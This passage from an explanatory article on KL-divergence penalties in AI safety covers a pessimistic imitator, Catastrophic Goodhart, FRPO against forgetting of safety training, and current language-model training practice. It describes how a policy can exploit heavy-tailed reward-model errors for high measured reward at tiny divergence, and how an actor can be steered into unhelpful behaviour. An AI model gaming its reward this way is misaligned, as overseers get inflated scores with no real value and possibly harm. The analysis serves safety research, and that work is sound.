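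The experiment shows that an actor can steer an imitator into simple, unhelpful behaviour with a fairly small budget. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies are generally simple. The results also rest on only three runs for each budget, after they discarded a fourth 10-nat run because the actor had learned too little.

### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that uses, for each action, the lowest probability assigned by any plausible hypothesis. For example, if three hypotheses about the trusted driver remain plausible, the imitator uses the lowest of their three probabilities for each action.

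| Hypothesis | fast | careful | stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 |
| pessimistic imitator | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The pessimistic probabilities add up to 0.80, and the imitator asks a person for help in the remaining 20% of cases. If one of the hypotheses is true, no pessimistic probability is higher than the driver's real one, so any actor within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the driver. A finite budget excludes any action that the driver never takes, because that action has zero probability. Kosoy's delegative actor uses a weaker test, which requires only that every surviving hypothesis give the action some probability.

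On the oily floor, plausible hypotheses about the driver would probably disagree widely, so the program would often ask for help and would need continued supervision. Cohen and two co-authors proved earlier that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite over an unlimited time. The probability of asking therefore tends to zero, but the total number of requests may not be small. If the probability fell as 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the program would still ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps.

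Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. An ensemble of models might work, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. They also accept that an actor kept close to human behaviour will not reach the highest possible performance.

### When the reward is wrong

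The actor's reward can be wrong even if the advisor is sound. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and a language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage, because the reward model is most accurate on answers like those it was trained on.

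Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward of an answer as

U = V + X,

where V is its true value and X is the reward model's error. They show that the penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

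Suppose that under the reference model the error is independent of true value and exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. Answers with errors above t then have an average error of 2t. Now suppose the actor gives these answers a total probability of 5/t and otherwise behaves like the reference. They contribute (5/t) · 2t = 10 to the average measured reward, whatever the value of t.

| t | Share of answers with errors above t, reference | Share, actor | Gain in measured reward | Gain in true value | D(π‖μ) in nats |
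|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 9.9 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.5% | 10.0 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.05% | 10.0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.005% | 10.0 | 0 | 0.0006 |

Replacing 5/t with 50/t would raise the gain to about 100, and the divergence could still be made as small as we like by choosing a large enough t. No value of β solves the problem, because the formula for the best policy requires the average of exp(U/β) under the reference, and that average is infinite. By contrast, if the probability of an error above t were e^(−t), raising the average error by 10 would require at least 7.6 nats of divergence.

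The actor in this example is nearly identical to the reference and isn't harmful, though its high measured reward has no real value. It becomes dangerous if harm is heavy-tailed, as financial losses can be. If X measured harm, the actor in the last row would increase average harm by 10 at a divergence of 0.0006 nats. A small KL divergence limits how often harm happens, but it doesn't limit the average amount of harm if severity has no upper bound.

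Light-tailed errors are less of a problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the actor's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the average, but its errors on the other answers have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large errors. However high a score we demand, the average true value approaches only one standard deviation. (Kwa and colleagues give this limit as zero, but even among ordinary answers the better ones are more likely to pass a high threshold.)

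They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Raising the probability of the best sequence to 1% would add about 13 nats of divergence but increase the average reward by less than 0.03, so that sequence is not an efficient way to exploit the model. A stronger search might still find one that is.

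Limiting the range of the reward prevents heavy-tailed errors, but clipping can give a trading program the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a large one. A limited range also isn't enough to keep the actor safe. The actor in the silent-teacher experiment went wrong even though the reward for each reply was always between 0 and 1.

### When someone trains the actor further

A developer may train a safe actor again for another purpose and weaken its safe behaviour without intending to. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, prepare for this during the safety training itself. Their method, FRPO, looks for a policy π that keeps a high reward even after the worst change within a KL limit:

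maximise over π: ( lowest average reward of any policy Q with D(Q‖π) ≤ ρ ) − β · D(π‖reference).

Here π plays the part of the advisor for its own later versions, Q. The divergence is an average over prompts, so Q may change a lot on some prompts if it changes little on others. For a fixed setting λ, the first part becomes

−λ · ln E[ exp(−r/λ) ],

the risk-averse form of the entropic risk measure. A small λ gives more weight to the lowest rewards.

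Suppose one policy scores 1 on 95% of its answers and 0 on the other 5%, while a second policy always scores 0.9. The first has the higher average, 0.95, but with λ = 0.2 its FRPO score is only 0.58, compared with 0.9 for the second. The first policy is fragile because later training can make its bad answers more common, while the second has none to amplify. Raising the first policy's share of bad answers from 5% to 50% takes a KL divergence of only 0.83 nats.

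Sabbaghi and colleagues trained two language models, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either FRPO or GRPO. They then trained the models further on general instructions or school mathematics. With λ = 0.2, the FRPO models refused harmful requests more often afterwards than the GRPO models. Mistral still lost some safety when trained on mathematics, but more slowly with FRPO than with GRPO. The FRPO version scored 56.2 in mathematics and the GRPO version scored 55.5, so the FRPO version's better safety didn't come from learning less.

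A second experiment used mathematical skill instead of safety. The researchers trained models on mathematics and then on programming, and ran the programming stage three times.

| First training method | Mathematics before programming | Mathematics after | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
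| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

The results support the method better than its worst-case guarantee. The derivation limits the divergence of whole answers, but Sabbaghi and colleagues choose λ using the divergence per token, which was usually between 0.02 and 0.3 nats. A 100-token answer at 0.1 nats per token has a total divergence of 10 nats. With the reward spread they measured, their formula would then give λ ≈ 0.016 instead of 0.2. The later training in these tests was also ordinary, not a deliberate attempt to remove the model's safety.

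### KL penalties in current language-model training

RLHF still typically includes a KL penalty, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but the penalty has become optional in training for mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answer. Cohen and colleagues' 2024 statement that all cutting-edge language models used KL regularisation towards a predictive base model is therefore now too broad.

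According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, the best strength for the KL penalty depends on the subject, and a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Several research projects leave the penalty out. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, sets β to zero, and so do the main experiments in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026). *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because the policy and a reference model didn't both fit into the memory of two graphics processors. Most of these projects involve small or medium-sized open models, so they are weak evidence about how companies train closed ones.

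The effect of removing the penalty varies. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a model with 1.7 billion parameters stayed stable without it, and its accuracy in mathematics changed little. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles both images and text learned to reason faster at first without the penalty, but its reasoning later declined, and it did worse on general tests throughout.

Some training methods keep a KL penalty but change its reference policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises divergence from the policy that produced the latest batch of data. Without this penalty, GRPO's errors increased during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. This kind of reference stabilises learning but doesn't tie the model to behaviour that anyone has judged safe.

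Other methods periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does this because the KL penalty eventually dominates training and stops further improvement. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a moving reference to keep a model from shortening its answers too abruptly. In RLHF experiments, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference worked better than keeping β fixed or reducing it on a schedule.

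A moving reference limits how far the actor moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. If each round of training reaches its best policy before the reference is reset, five rounds produce the same policy as a single round with β/5. In the workshop with β = 5, the risk would rise from 1.4% after the first round to 6.9% after the fifth, even though each round keeps the actor close to its current reference.

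*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a related failure called reference drift. The measured reward keeps rising while the model moves away from its original reference and its scores on separate tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. The guide recommends a KL coefficient of at least 0.001. If the reference is meant to preserve the original model's abilities, it advises keeping the reference fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping training earlier.
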